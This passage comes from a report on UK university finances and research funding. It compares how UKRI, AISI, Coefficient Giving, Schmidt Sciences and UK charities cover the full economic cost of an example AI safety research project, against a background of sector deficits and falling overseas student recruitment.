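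Universities seem to trim staff time more than other costs. Universities UK, which represents the sector, asked institutions in September 2026 what happened most often when a fully costed bid exceeded a funder's limit. Of the 36 that replied, ten said they reduced investigators' time and three said they reduced the project's scope, according to Salmon. Two absorbed the difference, three did not submit the bid, and one cut equipment, consumables or travel. The other 17 said it varied too much to generalise. The sample is small, and the answers don't show whether investigators still worked the hours that had been cut.

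Trimming can make sense for the university as well as for the applicant. The trimmed grant pays about £107,000 and the project requires only £70,000 of new spending, so the university ends up with as much as £37,000 more than it would have without the grant. The case is weaker when there is no limit, because the full bid would bring in £11,500 more. Trimming would then leave the university better off on average only if it raised the chance of success by nearly a third, say from 20 percent to more than 26 percent.

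### UKRI's changes and the dispute over responsibility

UKRI has changed several of its rules in response. For calls that opened from 1 April 2025, it pays 80 percent of the cost of all equipment, with exceptions such as some infrastructure schemes that it funds in full. In the same announcement, it raised the threshold above which applicants must justify a purchase as capital equipment from £10,000 to £25,000, and clarified that it does not expect matched funding by default. Separately, it increased the indexation rate from 0.81 to 2.48 percent.

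Under new grant terms introduced in April 2026, UKRI can reimburse the cost of adjustments for disabled staff if the need arises after a grant has started and the grant cannot cover the cost. UKRI also limits extensions without extra funding to six months over the life of a grant, unless the reason is personal, such as illness or parental leave. Delays in recruiting staff or obtaining visas count towards the six months, which could be awkward for an AI safety group that recruits abroad.

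These changes can't account for much of the rise in recovery to 69.8 percent, because the 2024–25 returns cover a financial year that for most universities ended in July 2025, by which time few if any grants from the new calls would have started. The changes may also have little effect on desk-based research, since the equipment rule matters mostly to laboratories. Indexation should help more because it applies to salaries.

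In July 2026 UKRI wrote in *Accurately costing projects to improve research financial sustainability* that the belief that assessors prefer cheaper bids is "misleading", and that applicants should state the genuine scope and cost of their work even where a call has a funding limit. On this view, if the limit covers only eleven months of research, a group should propose eleven months rather than understate the cost of twelve.

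This is reasonable for a bid considered alone, but applicants compete. If one group trims its professor's time and offers twelve months of research for £134,000, and another costs its bid honestly and offers eleven months for £136,000, a panel that wants value for money may well choose the first. UKRI's statement includes no figures on whether cheaper bids succeed more often, so applicants have little reason to stop believing that they do. Publishing success rates by cost, for bids of similar quality, would be a better test.

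Universities UK's *Recovery of full economic costs* (2026) calls for indexation to follow actual costs, particularly staff costs, and for UKRI to allow adjustments to grants it awarded when inflation was unusually high. It also calls for all the research councils to apply the policy on matched funding consistently, which suggests that some universities still feel pressure to contribute.

UKRI probably bears most of the responsibility for losses from inflation, since it sets the indexation rate and forbids contingency funds. Universities have more control over what they charge for their facilities. Responsibility for under-costed staff time is harder to assign, because applicants choose to trim it, but limits encourage them to do so and universities approve the bids. Some universities may not be able to notice the loss, since eight of the 36 institutions in the Universities UK survey did not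 know their recovery rate in a form they could use to make decisions.

Some universities now require investigators to commit at least 20 percent of their time between them to a project. A university that does this alone may put its applicants at a disadvantage, so Vorley and colleagues suggest that UKRI could publish guidelines for all universities. For example, it might normally expect the leader of a £1.3 million project to spend between 20 and 40 percent of their time on it. A fixed minimum would suit small projects less well. If the professor in the example needs only a tenth of the year, a 20 percent rule would add £18,000 to the full economic cost for time the project does not use.

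## University deficits since 2023 and the money that covers research losses

When a research council pays about £103,000 towards the £148,000 example project, overseas students' fees are the largest source of money for the other £45,000. The surplus on those fees was still growing in 2024–25. But universities' total costs grew slightly faster than their income that year, and overseas recruitment fell sharply in autumn 2026.

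### How other activities pay for research

TRAC compares the income and full economic cost of each of a university's activities. The table gives the Office for Students' totals for 128 institutions in England and Northern Ireland in 2024–25.

| Activity | Income (£ million) | Full economic cost (£ million) | Surplus or loss (£ million) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly funded teaching | 14,492 | 16,163 | −1,670 | 89.7% |
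| Other teaching, mainly of overseas students | 11,167 | 7,597 | +3,570 | 147.0% |
| Research | 10,944 | 16,433 | −5,489 | 66.6% |
| Residences, catering, consultancy and other services | 7,404 | 7,762 | −358 | 95.4% |
| Investments, donations and other non-commercial income | 2,030 | 229 | +1,801 | n/a |
| Total | 46,038 | 48,184 | −2,146 | 95.5% |

The three loss-making activities lost £7,517 million between them. The surplus on overseas teaching covered a little under half of this, and investments and donations covered about a quarter, which left £2,146 million uncovered.

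Nobody can say which surplus paid for which loss, because the money goes into the same accounts. If the surplus on overseas teaching went entirely to research, it covered 65 percent of the research loss. If it went first to home students and to services such as catering, only £1,542 million was left for research, or 28 percent of the loss. The investment income is less dependable than it looks, because it includes gains that universities cannot spend until they sell the investments.

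The £5,489 million loss on research is the figure after universities received £2,102 million in block grant, through QR and its Northern Irish equivalent. Without that money, the loss would have been £7,591 million. More than a third of this larger loss, £2,719 million, came from research that universities fund themselves, such as an academic's own work without a grant. A university could therefore reduce its research losses considerably without turning down any grants, by giving academics less time for unfunded work. This could still harm an AI safety group, whose members may need that time to develop ideas before anyone will pay for them.

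The gap has grown over the long term. Research recovered 77.8 percent of its full economic cost in 2010–11, the highest rate on record. At that rate, the loss in 2024–25 would have been about £3.6 billion, though the comparison is approximate because the method has changed since 2010–11.

Overseas students on taught courses paid an average of about £21,500 in 2024–25, going by the totals in the Office for Students' *Financial sustainability of higher education providers in England* (2026). If just under a third of that was surplus, as in the TRAC figures, each student contributed about £6,900. A university would need six or seven of these students to cover the £45,000 for the example project. But losing only two would reduce its income by nearly the same amount, because when a student does not enrol, the university loses the whole fee and still has to pay the lecturer and heat the building.

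These totals exclude universities in Scotland and Wales, such as Edinburgh and Strathclyde, which depend on overseas students in much the same way. Subtracting the table's figures from the UK totals leaves 22 institutions, which lost about £810 million on research and made a surplus of £554 million on teaching that receives no public funding. Their overall shortfall was 5.7 percent of income, compared with 4.7 percent in England and Northern Ireland.

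### Two meanings of "deficit"

The 128 institutions spent £44,668 million and had an operating surplus of £1,370 million, or 3 percent of income. The £2,146 million shortfall appears only once TRAC adds the sustainability margin to their costs. That year the margin was £3,515 million, and the surplus covered 39 percent of it.

A university with an operating surplus and a TRAC deficit can pay this year's bills, but it may not be able to afford the buildings and equipment it will need later. For an AI safety group, that might mean using an ageing computing cluster because the university keeps delaying its replacement.

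The margin accounts for only a small part of the loss on research. Research's share of the margin was probably about £1.1 billion, so research would still have lost about £4.4 billion if TRAC had counted only what universities spent.

The operating surplus also depended on £975 million from new donations, endowments, capital grants and similar items, some of which universities will spend over many years. Without this money, the surplus would have been £395 million, less than 1 percent of income.

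The regulator counts deficits in the ordinary accounting sense, with some adjustments for items such as pension provisions. A university can run this kind of deficit without being about to run out of money, because its accounts include costs, such as depreciation, that require no cash that year. The regulator therefore also monitors cash flow and liquidity, which is roughly the number of days a university could keep paying its bills from the money it has available. In November 2025 it estimated that one in six institutions would have less than 30 days' liquidity in 2025–26, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Radical’ action needed as half of providers still face deficits* (2025).

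These measures can lead a university to opposite decisions about a grant. A university short of cash might welcome the example project because it would bring in more than it adds to spending, while one with enough cash but a large TRAC deficit might prefer to reduce the research it does at a loss.

### Pay, fees and visas

Staff costs at the 128 institutions rose by £942 million in 2024–25, more than the £889 million increase in their income. Besides ordinary pay rises, about half of the institutions that submit TRAC returns had to contribute more to the Teachers' Pension Scheme from April 2024. Employers' national insurance contributions, a tax on wages, also went up in spring 2025. Kernohan, deputy editor of the higher education website Wonkhe, found from universities' published accounts that the large former polytechnics were particularly badly affected. Many older universities belong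 to a different pension scheme, which currently has no deficit for them to pay off.

Universities have found it easier to control operating costs other than pay. These rose by 0.4 percent, well below inflation. Kernohan reports that universities have postponed or questioned spending on maintenance, consumables and subscriptions, and warns that this will cause problems later. They also spent £243 million on restructuring, 47 percent more than the year before.

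**Home students.** The government caps the fees that universities in England can charge home undergraduates. *Funding and Governing Higher Education in the Public Interest* (Ivancheva and Prichard, 2026), a briefing for the University and College Union, puts the real value of fees at a third less than a decade ago. The reported loss on publicly funded teaching fell from £1,720 million to £1,670 million in 2024–25 because the new method for sharing out the sustainability margin took an estimated £204 million off the cost of this teaching. Without that change, the loss would have grown by about £150 million.

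Times Higher Education's *Russell Group backs higher fees as £3,000 loss per student revealed* (2026) gives a much larger loss per student than the national average of about £1,100, which is the TRAC loss divided by the roughly 1.5 million home students on taught courses in England. Higher teaching costs at research universities might explain some of the difference. If so, the universities most likely to have an AI safety group also need a larger surplus from elsewhere to cover teaching losses before they can fund research losses.

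The government now raises the fee cap in line with inflation, which should slow the growth of these losses but will not restore the value that fees have lost. The increases help most where universities can fill their places, and Kernohan points out that universities that rely on home undergraduates often struggle to recruit them.

**Overseas students.** Universities set their own fees for overseas students, but the government controls the visas. In January 2024 it stopped many postgraduates from bringing family members with them, according to *UK universities face ‘financial crisis’ as international student numbers fall* (Barral, 2026). The number of overseas students on taught postgraduate courses in England fell by 15.6 percent in 2024–25, and income from their fees fell from £5.5 billion to £5.0 billion. Fees from overseas undergraduates made up most of the difference. Undergraduate numbers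 rose by only 1 percent, but their fees brought in 8.9 percent more, mainly because universities earned more from each student.

The surplus on this teaching therefore rose from £3,282 million to £3,570 million in a year when overseas numbers fell, partly because TRAC assigned less cost to it. Some of that cost may have moved to other activities, since a university with fewer overseas students still has to pay for its library and most of its lecturers. The surplus was still available for cross-subsidy in 2025, but it depended more heavily on rising fees.

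The government plans to charge universities a levy of £925 a year for each overseas student, starting in 2028. For the 517,000 overseas students in England in 2024–25, the levy would have come to about £480 million, or 13 percent of that year's surplus on overseas and other privately funded teaching. The Office for Students predicts a cost of £570 million. Universities could pass some of this on by raising fees, but would risk losing more students.

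Ivancheva and Prichard accept that universities are short of money but also blame borrowing, building programmes and weak oversight by governing bodies. They argue that under-funding alone cannot explain why universities in similar conditions are in very different financial positions. This seems right about individual universities, but nationally, interest and other finance costs fell by 26 percent in 2024–25 to £468 million, about 1 percent of spending. Debt is therefore unlikely to explain much of the national shortage of money, even if it has harmed a few heavily indebted universities.

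### Forecasts and outcomes

In November 2024 the regulator estimated that 72 percent of English providers could be in deficit by 2025–26, and that 40 percent would have fewer than 30 days' liquidity (FE News' *40% of Universities at Risk of Cash Crisis as Student Numbers Fall*). The Independent reported that the same modelling projected net annual income would fall by £3.4 billion. Later estimates were much lower.

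| Published | Basis | Financial year | Providers in deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Regulator's model, if providers took no action | 2025–26 | 72% |
| May 2025 | Providers' own forecasts | 2025–26 | 34% |
| November 2025 | Regulator's model | 2025–26 | 45% |
| May 2026 | Audited results | 2024–25 | 35.8% |
| May 2026 | Forecast with the annual report | 2025–26 | 42.7% |

The first forecast was a warning about what would happen if universities did nothing, so a lower result would not prove it wrong. Universities have since cut costs, and home fees have gone up. But the 72 percent figure does not describe universities' actual finances.

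The 35.8 percent figure is not enough to settle this either, because it covers the year before. The latest figure for 2025–26 is the 42.7 percent in the Office for Students' *OfS warns against persistent over-optimism*. Most providers submit their audited accounts about five months after the financial year ends, so the actual result should be available in 2027.

Universities expected 44.2 percent of providers to be in deficit in 2024–25, but only 35.8 percent were, even though they recruited fewer students than planned. The number of new overseas students fell by 7.7 percent, to 9 percent below forecast. Higher fees and spending cuts probably made up for the shortfall in students. A university that avoids a deficit by leaving posts vacant may have less capacity for research.

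In May 2026, universities were still forecasting rapid growth, with 19.9 percent more UK students and 22.5 percent more overseas students by 2028–29 than in 2024–25. The regulator calculated that a growing population of 18-year-olds could add about 39,000 UK undergraduate entrants over that period if the proportion going to university stayed the same, but universities were forecasting 76,000 more.

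The regulator estimated that 58.4 percent of providers would be in deficit by 2028–29 if recruitment stayed flat from 2025–26, and 70.3 percent in its most severe scenario. Like the 72 percent figure, these estimates assume that universities take no further action, so they are more useful for judging how much universities may have to cut than for predicting how many will report a deficit.

The regulator's outlook was much worse in its next update, on 3 December 2026. Universities had forecast in May that their finances would recover in 2026–27, but the regulator now expects them to deteriorate. Overseas students need a confirmation of acceptance from a university before they can apply for a visa. Universities issued 7.9 percent fewer of these to undergraduates than a year earlier and 18.9 percent fewer to postgraduates, according to Wonkhe's *OfS sees risks to sector financial stability*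 (2026). They had forecast 5.4 percent more new undergraduates and 2.5 percent more new postgraduates. The number who enrol could be lower still, because some students with a confirmation never arrive.

Hürriyet Daily News' *English universities struggle with foreign student dropoff* reports that universities expect £1.4 billion less income in 2026–27 than they forecast in their last annual returns. Their income may not fall from the previous year, but the shortfall is about as large as the whole operating surplus in the 2024–25 TRAC figures, so universities that had already committed the money will have to find savings quickly.

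### Is there a sector-wide crisis?

Almost every university faces higher staff costs and uncertain recruitment, but their finances vary too much to be described accurately as a "sector-wide crisis". In 2024–25 the combined surplus of the 279 providers in the regulator's annual report rose by 14.7 percent, after adjustments for pensions and investment gains. Small, medium-sized and specialist institutions accounted for the improvement. As groups, the large research-intensive universities and the large teaching universities both did worse than the year before.

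Results also varied widely within each group. Nearly half of the large research-intensive universities increased their surplus, while results declined at nearly half of the small and medium-sized providers. Kernohan found 44 deficits in 132 sets of published accounts from England, Scotland and Northern Ireland. Most of the institutions in deficit, including three Russell Group members, had been in surplus a year earlier.

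The result also depends on the measure. The operating surplus of the 128 institutions in the TRAC figures fell by about a sixth in the same year, from roughly £1,650 million. TRAC leaves out many of the small providers that improved, and it includes gains on investments. The surplus on investments, donations and other non-commercial activity fell by £194 million, which could explain most of the decline. Neither measure shows a collapse, but TRAC is the better guide to universities that do a lot of research.

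The large research universities recruited better than the others in the autumn of 2026. They had expected their intake of UK undergraduates to fall by 2.5 percent, but it rose by 4.3 percent, according to Wonkhe's *What does OfS think students are for?* (2026). Every other group recruited fewer UK undergraduates than it had forecast. Since the total number of UK undergraduates was flat, the research universities' extra students came at the expense of other institutions. The research universities also issued 6.7 percent more confirmations to overseas undergraduates, while the large teaching universities issued 37.2 percent fewer to overseas postgraduates.

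Extra home students help a research university's finances less than extra overseas students do, because publicly funded teaching recovers less than 90 percent of its full cost on average. Only the overseas undergraduates are likely to produce a lasting surplus that can pay for research.

The regulator has classed 15 universities as having "acute" financial concerns, its second most serious category, and another 58 universities and colleges as having "actual" concerns (This Day's *UK Varsities Face £1.4bn Funding Shortfall As Foreign Student Enrolment Falls* (2026)). Most providers are in neither category.

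The government's industrial strategy advisory council considers university finances a "material strategic risk" to the strategy and wants an urgent review, according to Wonkhe's *Industrial strategy advisory council rings the alarm about HE funding* (2026). Libby Hackett, chief executive of the Russell Group, spoke in May of "unprecedented financial strain" across large parts of the sector, as quoted in Times Higher Education's *Two-fifths of universities expect deficits amid student downturn*. The Russell Group is campaigning for higher fees, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but "strain" is a more accurate description of most universities than "crisis".

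### Universities with AI safety groups

Many British AI safety groups are at large research universities. Most of the universities where ARIA has funded work on safeguarded AI are in the Russell Group, although Strathclyde and Heriot-Watt are not. National figures cannot show which of these universities can still afford to subsidise research. Kernohan does not name the three Russell Group members that fell into deficit, and the regulator publishes its forecasts only for groups of universities.

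Only 10 large research-intensive universities would be in deficit even under the regulator's most damaging scenario, according to Wonkhe's *The financial state of the sector in England for 2026* (2026). Most of the additional deficits would be at small and medium-sized providers that mainly teach. AI safety groups are therefore probably in safer institutions than the average British academic, although their universities may still cut jobs. In the opinion article *How to save British universities*, O'Hara (2026) writes that the sector has lost tens of thousands of jobs, most recently at Dundee, Hertfordshire and Exeter, which belongs to the Russell Group.

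A researcher's job security may depend as much on the department as on the university. Over the past five years, undergraduate numbers in England have grown notably in engineering, technology and computing, but fallen in humanities and languages and in the natural and mathematical sciences. A philosophy or mathematics department that employs AI safety researchers may therefore have a weaker case for keeping its posts than a computing department. A computing department that relies on overseas master's students would still be exposed to the fall in postgraduate recruitment.

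Financial pressure can also reduce research without redundancies. According to Wonkhe, the regulator noted in its May report that the number of students per academic was rising, and warned that lower capital spending could allow buildings to deteriorate. If the professor in the example project had to teach more students, it would be harder to protect the 22 days for research that the university had promised in its bid.

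A researcher whose salary comes from a grant is fairly well protected while the grant lasts, because the university would save little by cutting the post and could lose the income. The risk is greater when the grant ends. If the next grant starts four months later, someone has to pay £20,000 to keep a researcher who costs £60,000 a year, and a university that is cutting permanent posts may be unwilling to do so.

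## What each funder of AI safety research pays

A funder that pays "100 percent" can give a university less than one that pays 80 percent, because funders apply their percentages to different costs. UKRI pays a share of the full economic cost, which includes overheads. AISI's Alignment Project pays all the costs it counts as eligible, which may include only part of the overheads. The main American philanthropic funders pay direct costs plus about 10 percent.

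In the £148,000 example project, most funders would pay the £70,000 of new spending in full. They differ over the £12,000 for the professor's time, and differ much more over the £66,000 of overheads.

### UKRI and AISI's first grants

UKRI pays 80 percent of nearly every cost. For the example project, it would pay £118,400, including £52,800 towards the overheads but only £56,000 towards the £70,000 of new spending.

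UKRI sometimes pays a higher rate for training. In its call for the Fundamental AI Research Lab, EPSRC offered up to 100 percent of the cost of a separate six-year training grant, with a full economic cost of up to £1.9 million.

AISI's first grant scheme, which funded the 20 projects on risks to infrastructure and society, probably paid the same rate as UKRI. AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants* referred academics to EPSRC's guidance on costs, and gave a rate of 80 percent of full economic cost for subcontractors. Each project could receive up to £200,000. EPSRC and Innovate UK organised the peer review, and AISI made the final choice.

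Other parts of government often pay more than the research councils. According to the University of Warwick's *Funder Rules*, central government bodies should generally pay the full economic cost unless their own rules differ. This presumption would apply to ARIA, which is offering teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each in a cybersecurity call listed in its *Funding opportunities*. It would also apply to AISI, as part of a government department, but AISI has its own rules for the Alignment Project.

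### The Alignment Project

*The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* commits AISI to paying 100 percent of a project's eligible costs, including staff, materials, travel, software licences and cloud computing. For overheads, applicants can claim nothing, 20 percent of labour costs, or a sum they calculate for AISI to review.

The example project has labour costs of £72,000, so the 20 percent option would add £14,400 to direct costs of £82,000. The university would receive £96,400, or 65 percent of the full economic cost. If it claimed no overheads, it would receive £82,000, or 55 percent.

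Under the calculated option, the university could receive as much as £148,000, but AISI accepts only overheads that directly affect and support the project. AISI might question an indirect rate that is the same for every researcher, however little they use the library, or the sustainability margin, which isn't money the university has spent. If AISI rejected only the margin, the university would receive about £137,000, or 93 percent of the £148,000. To match UKRI's £118,400, the university would need AISI to accept £36,400 of overheads, a little over half the amount calculated under TRAC.

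AISI says it can process a successful application much faster under the 20 percent option, because that option requires no further documents. For the example project, choosing it could cost the university up to £51,600.

Researchers have another reason to prefer the 20 percent option, because AISI normally caps its grants at £1 million, including overheads. If a larger project had costs in the same proportions as the example, a £1 million grant would pay for about £850,000 of direct costs under that option, but only about £550,000 if AISI paid the overheads in full. The researchers could do about 50 percent more work with the 20 percent option, but the university would have to cover the extra overheads.

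AISI pays for staff time on the project only if a full audit trail supports it. This is stricter than TRAC, which accepts estimates. If the professor in the example kept no adequate record, the university would lose the £12,000 and the £2,400 of overheads on it, and would receive £82,000. But AISI counts project managers as direct staff if they directly support the research, so a university can recover some administrative costs it might otherwise have treated as overheads.

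AISI will pay for equipment if the project accounts for more than half of its use, but it deducts whatever the equipment is still worth at the end. For a £20,000 server worth £12,000 when the project finished, AISI would pay £8,000. Renting cloud computing avoids this deduction. The year-long example is longer than the four to six months AISI assumes in its guidance, but a shorter project with the same staffing would recover the same percentages.

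On joint projects, only the host organisation can claim overheads. If the professor worked at the host university and the researcher at another, the 20 percent option would probably yield £2,400 instead of £14,400, and the two universities together would recover 57 percent of the full cost.

Like UKRI, AISI does not pay for contingencies. It also excludes staff training and contributions in kind. These rules are from the 2025 round, and AISI's future academic grants may have different ones.

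### Payment in arrears

AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, so the university spends the money first and then claims it back. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each payment depends on a report of progress against agreed milestones. AISI may make one payment in advance only in exceptional circumstances.

The example project requires about £5,800 of new spending a month. If AISI paid a month after each claim, the university would have to advance up to two months' spending, or about £12,000. At 5 percent interest, that would cost about £600 over a year, trivial compared with the shortfall on overheads. A missed milestone could matter more. If the researcher's visa arrived late and the first results slipped by three months, AISI might delay its payments while the university kept paying the researcher's salary.

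AISI's Challenge Fund originally paid only when a project was complete. On those terms, the university would have had to advance the whole £70,000 for the example project. A large university can easily do that, but a small charity might have had to turn the grant down. Three months after the launch, AISI responded to applicants' feedback by switching to monthly payments, mainly to help smaller organisations with their cash flow.

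### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving's *Policy on Indirect Costs* limits universities' overheads to 10 percent of direct costs. If the university charged for the professor's time, direct costs would be £82,000 and the grant could be £90,200, or 61 percent of the full economic cost. If it charged only for the new spending, the grant would be £77,000, or 52 percent.

The policy appears to let a university charge for the professor's time. It defines indirect costs as general operating and administrative expenses that are "not directly allocated to or identified with a specific project", and the professor's 22 days are for this project alone. A university that leaves this time out, perhaps to make the bid cheaper, gives up £13,200.

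Estates costs are more ambiguous. TRAC classes them as directly allocated, so a university could argue that they are direct costs under the policy too. If Coefficient Giving agreed, the grant would rise to £102,300, or 69 percent. But the estates charge is an average share of the cost of running the university's buildings, which Coefficient Giving could reasonably count as general operations.

The university is unlikely to get more by negotiating over the rate itself, because Coefficient Giving calls its limit for universities "non-negotiable". It typically allows other organisations 15 percent, so a non-profit research institute with the same £82,000 of direct costs could receive £94,300, which is £4,100 more than a university.

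The cap also favours cloud computing over a university's own machines. If a group spends £10,000 on cloud services, Coefficient Giving can pay the £10,000 and another £1,000 for overheads. If the group instead uses a cluster that the university includes in its estates rate, as Imperial College London does with most of its equipment, the cost of the cluster has to come out of the 10 percent for overheads, unless Coefficient Giving accepts estates costs as direct costs.

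In a joint project, the lead university may not charge overheads on money it passes to its partners. It still has to check their spending and manage the contracts, so leading a large consortium could cost it more than doing all the work itself.

Coefficient Giving's payment terms are easier than AISI's. It seems to pay at least partly in advance, since it requires universities to return restricted money that they have neither spent nor committed when the grant ends. It also prefers to pay British organisations in pounds, which protects them from changes in the exchange rate. However, the legal checks on an overseas non-profit commonly take 45 to 90 days, unless the non-profit already has a valid certificate.

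### Schmidt Sciences and other safety funders

Schmidt Sciences also limits indirect costs to 10 percent, but of the whole award rather than of direct costs. Its *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) allows up to $100,000 of indirect costs in a $1 million award, which is about 11 percent of direct costs. Coefficient Giving's policy specifically rules out this method. The example project could receive £91,100 from Schmidt Sciences, £900 more than from Coefficient Giving. Schmidt Sciences explicitly accepts allocated as well as directly incurred staff salaries, so the university could almost certainly charge for the professor's time.

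Schmidt Sciences does not require co-funding and says its grant can cover the entire cost of a project. In the example, however, a British university would still be £56,900 short of the full economic cost. Both can be true only if Schmidt Sciences uses "cost" to mean direct costs plus a small allowance for overheads.

The awards can be much larger than AISI's. In the programme's 2026 call, Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to more than $5 million in the other, for projects of one to three years. It also offered computing, software engineering support and credits for commercial AI models.

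But Schmidt Sciences pays for long projects through a series of one-year gifts or grants, and funding for later years depends on progress. If a university gave the example researcher a three-year contract and the money stopped after the first year, the university could face another £120,000 in employment costs, unless the contract allowed it to end the post early. Schmidt Sciences may pay for several years at once if a university provides evidence that it has to secure the money before hiring someone.

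Schmidt Sciences advises universities outside the United States to use other money for American conferences in most cases, because its payments could otherwise be subject to US tax. A university can sometimes avoid the tax by supplying a form. If it can't, it might have to find part of the travel budget elsewhere, even though the grant would normally cover such new spending in full.

**Joint calls.** Funders of a joint call sometimes apply different cost rules. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a 2026 call for research on the risks of interacting AI agents, had four other funders: Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, ARIA and Google.org. The 10 percent limit on overheads applied only to projects that Schmidt Sciences funded, and each funder could add its own conditions. Applicants therefore had to set a budget without knowing whose rules would apply.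 The cautious choice was to keep overheads within 10 percent, although another funder might have paid more.

**Computing credits.** Some companies offer services instead of money. Thinking Machines' *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered researchers working on the safety of AI models that anyone can download up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, the company's model-training service. In the example project, these credits could replace part of the £10,000 for computing and travel, but the university would still need another funder for the researcher's salary. They suit a group that already has staff and needs only computing.

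### UK charities and the Charity Research Support Fund

UK charities typically pay all the direct costs of a project and none of the overheads, according to the University of Warwick. If a charity paid only the costs that arise because the project exists, the university would receive £70,000, or 47 percent of the full economic cost. The government makes up some of the difference through the Charity Research Support Fund, created in 2006 and now part of QR.

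According to UKRI's *QR Charity Support Fund technical guide*, Research England divides the fund among universities in proportion to their average eligible charity income over four years, rather than topping up individual grants. It multiplies the income by 1.12 for universities in inner London and by 1.08 for those in outer London. There is no minimum or maximum award.

Richards (2025), in *The Charity Research Support Fund*, calculated that the fund paid 18p for every £1 of charity income, down from 33p in 2008. Charities' spending had more than doubled since the fund began, while its budget had barely grown. Richards works for the Institute of Cancer Research, which gets most of its research income from charities and would gain from a more generous fund, but the calculation is plausible. A budget of £219 million at 18p in the pound implies eligible income of about £1.2 billion, close to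 what universities reported from UK charities in 2024–25.

At 18p in the pound, a £70,000 grant for the example project would earn the university another £12,600, bringing the total to £82,600, or 56 percent of the full economic cost. The university would receive the extra £12,600 over four years, at about £3,150 a year, because the formula uses a four-year average.

Because the fund is fixed, when one university receives more from it, the others receive less. If charities doubled their spending on AI safety in British universities, the government would not automatically increase the fund, so the rate per pound would fall slightly for everyone, including cancer researchers.

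**Overseas charities.** American philanthropic grants can count towards the fund, because Research England includes income from charities in the EU and elsewhere if they awarded it through open competition. *Finance record 2022/23* (2023), which the Higher Education Statistics Agency wrote for universities reporting their income, contains the detailed tests. An overseas funder must have exclusively charitable purposes, and charitable status in its own country is usually enough evidence of this. It must also choose projects through open competition and external peer review.

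The Schmidt Sciences programme looks likely to qualify, because it invites proposals from around the world and has both external reviewers and its own staff assess them. But Schmidt Sciences often pays its awards as gifts. The formula uses income from research grants and contracts, so a university that recorded the money as a donation might not receive the top-up.

Coefficient Giving's grants are harder to classify, and some may count while others do not. It usually recommends grants to other bodies, including the Good Ventures Foundation and funds at two American charities, so a university would have to check the status of whichever one paid. A grant that a programme officer arranged directly with one professor could still qualify, but only if the funder took outside expert advice and either was open to competing applications or had a good reason to restrict the choice.

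If a £90,200 grant from Coefficient Giving qualified, the top-up would be about £16,200, and the university would recover 72 percent of the full economic cost instead of 61 percent. AISI's grants would get no top-up because the fund excludes public money. The exclusion probably covers even the part of the Alignment Project that philanthropists paid for, since the university receives its grant from a government department.

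HESA advises universities to treat grants from large UK charities such as the Leverhulme Trust and the Wellcome Trust as generally eligible. A long-term grant counts for at most seven years, after which it must compete for money again and pass regular peer review.

### What universities recovered in 2024–25

The rules give only a nominal recovery rate, but the Office for Students publishes what universities in England and Northern Ireland actually recovered from each type of sponsor.

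| Sponsor or activity | Income (£ million) | Full economic cost (£ million) | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other government departments | 1,531 | 1,955 | 78.3% |
| Industry, including overseas charities | 1,362 | 1,780 | 76.5% |
| Research councils | 2,544 | 3,644 | 69.8% |
| UK charities | 1,175 | 2,107 | 55.8% |
| European Union | 299 | 536 | 55.7% |
| Training postgraduate researchers | 1,392 | 3,151 | 44.2% |

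**Government departments** had the highest rate, but still well below the 100 percent that the University of Warwick generally expects. Some of the gap may come from projects running over budget. If the overrun were about 15 percent, as it appeared to be for research-council projects, a department that paid the full original estimate would cover about 87 percent of the final cost. The rest probably comes from departments paying less than the full estimate. For example, the National Institute for Health and Care Research, which the health department funds, pays either 80 percent of the full economic cost or only the direct costs, depending on the scheme.

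Even if AISI accepted all the calculated overheads for the example project, the university might not recover 100 percent of the full economic cost. If the project cost 15 percent more than planned, AISI would still pay £148,000, but the cost would be about £170,000.

**Industry.** The 76.5 percent rate is weak evidence of what American philanthropies pay, because overseas charities are only part of the category. Suppose the projects they fund made up a tenth of the category's costs, and they paid 61 percent of that tenth, as Coefficient Giving would for the example project. The other sponsors would need to pay only 78 percent of their projects' costs for the average to be 76.5 percent. The rate is therefore compatible with low recovery on philanthropic grants, which no published figure separates from the rest of the category. The same grant may count as industry funding in these statistics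 and as charity funding when Research England calculates QR.

**UK charities.** Universities recovered a larger share of their costs from UK charities than the 47 percent in the example, perhaps because many charities fund laboratory work, where direct spending is a larger part of the cost. Some charities may also contribute to overheads. The recovery rate excludes the Charity Research Support Fund, which is counted with the rest of the block grant. Adding about £219 million from the fund would raise the rate to roughly 66 percent, still below the rate for research councils. The 66 percent figure slightly overstates the help UK charities' projects receive, since part of the fund is based on grants from overseas charities.

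One-off items such as new capital grants do not explain the order of the table. Without them, recovery would have been about 76 percent for government departments, 74 percent for industry and 55 percent for UK charities.

### The example project under each funder's terms

The table gives the most each funder would pay for the £148,000 project on the terms shown. The last column adds the Charity Research Support Fund at 18p in the pound, if the grant qualifies.

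| Funder and terms | Grant | Share of full cost | University has to find | Share with charity support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI Alignment Project, calculated overheads accepted in full | £148,000 | 100% | £0 | – |
| UKRI, and probably AISI's first grants | £118,400 | 80% | £29,600 | – |
| AISI Alignment Project, 20 percent of labour costs | £96,400 | 65% | £51,600 | – |
| Schmidt Sciences, with professor's time | £91,100 | 62% | £56,900 | 73% |
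| Coefficient Giving, with professor's time | £90,200 | 61% | £57,800 | 72% |
| AISI Alignment Project, no overheads | £82,000 | 55% | £66,000 | – |
| Coefficient Giving, without professor's time | £77,000 | 52% | £71,000 | 61% |
| UK charity, directly incurred costs only | £70,000 | 47% | £78,000 | 56% |

A government grant can be worth less to a university than a philanthropic one. The Alignment Project's 20 percent overhead option is worth only £6,200 more than a grant from Coefficient Giving, and about £10,000 less if the philanthropic grant earns the charity top-up. The choice of overhead option within the Alignment Project makes a much larger difference than the choice between AISI and an American foundation.

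Every grant in the table would cover the £70,000 of new spending, but the UK charity's grant would leave nothing for recruitment, administration or any other extra cost. UKRI's grant would leave £48,400 towards resources the university already pays for, and Coefficient Giving's would leave £20,200 if the university charged for the professor's time.

The order can also change with the type of project. Suppose the group needed another £100,000 of cloud computing. The full economic cost would rise by the same amount, to £248,000, because TRAC charges overheads on researchers but not on computing. UKRI would pay 80 percent of the increase, while the philanthropic funders would pay all of it and add their usual percentage for overheads.

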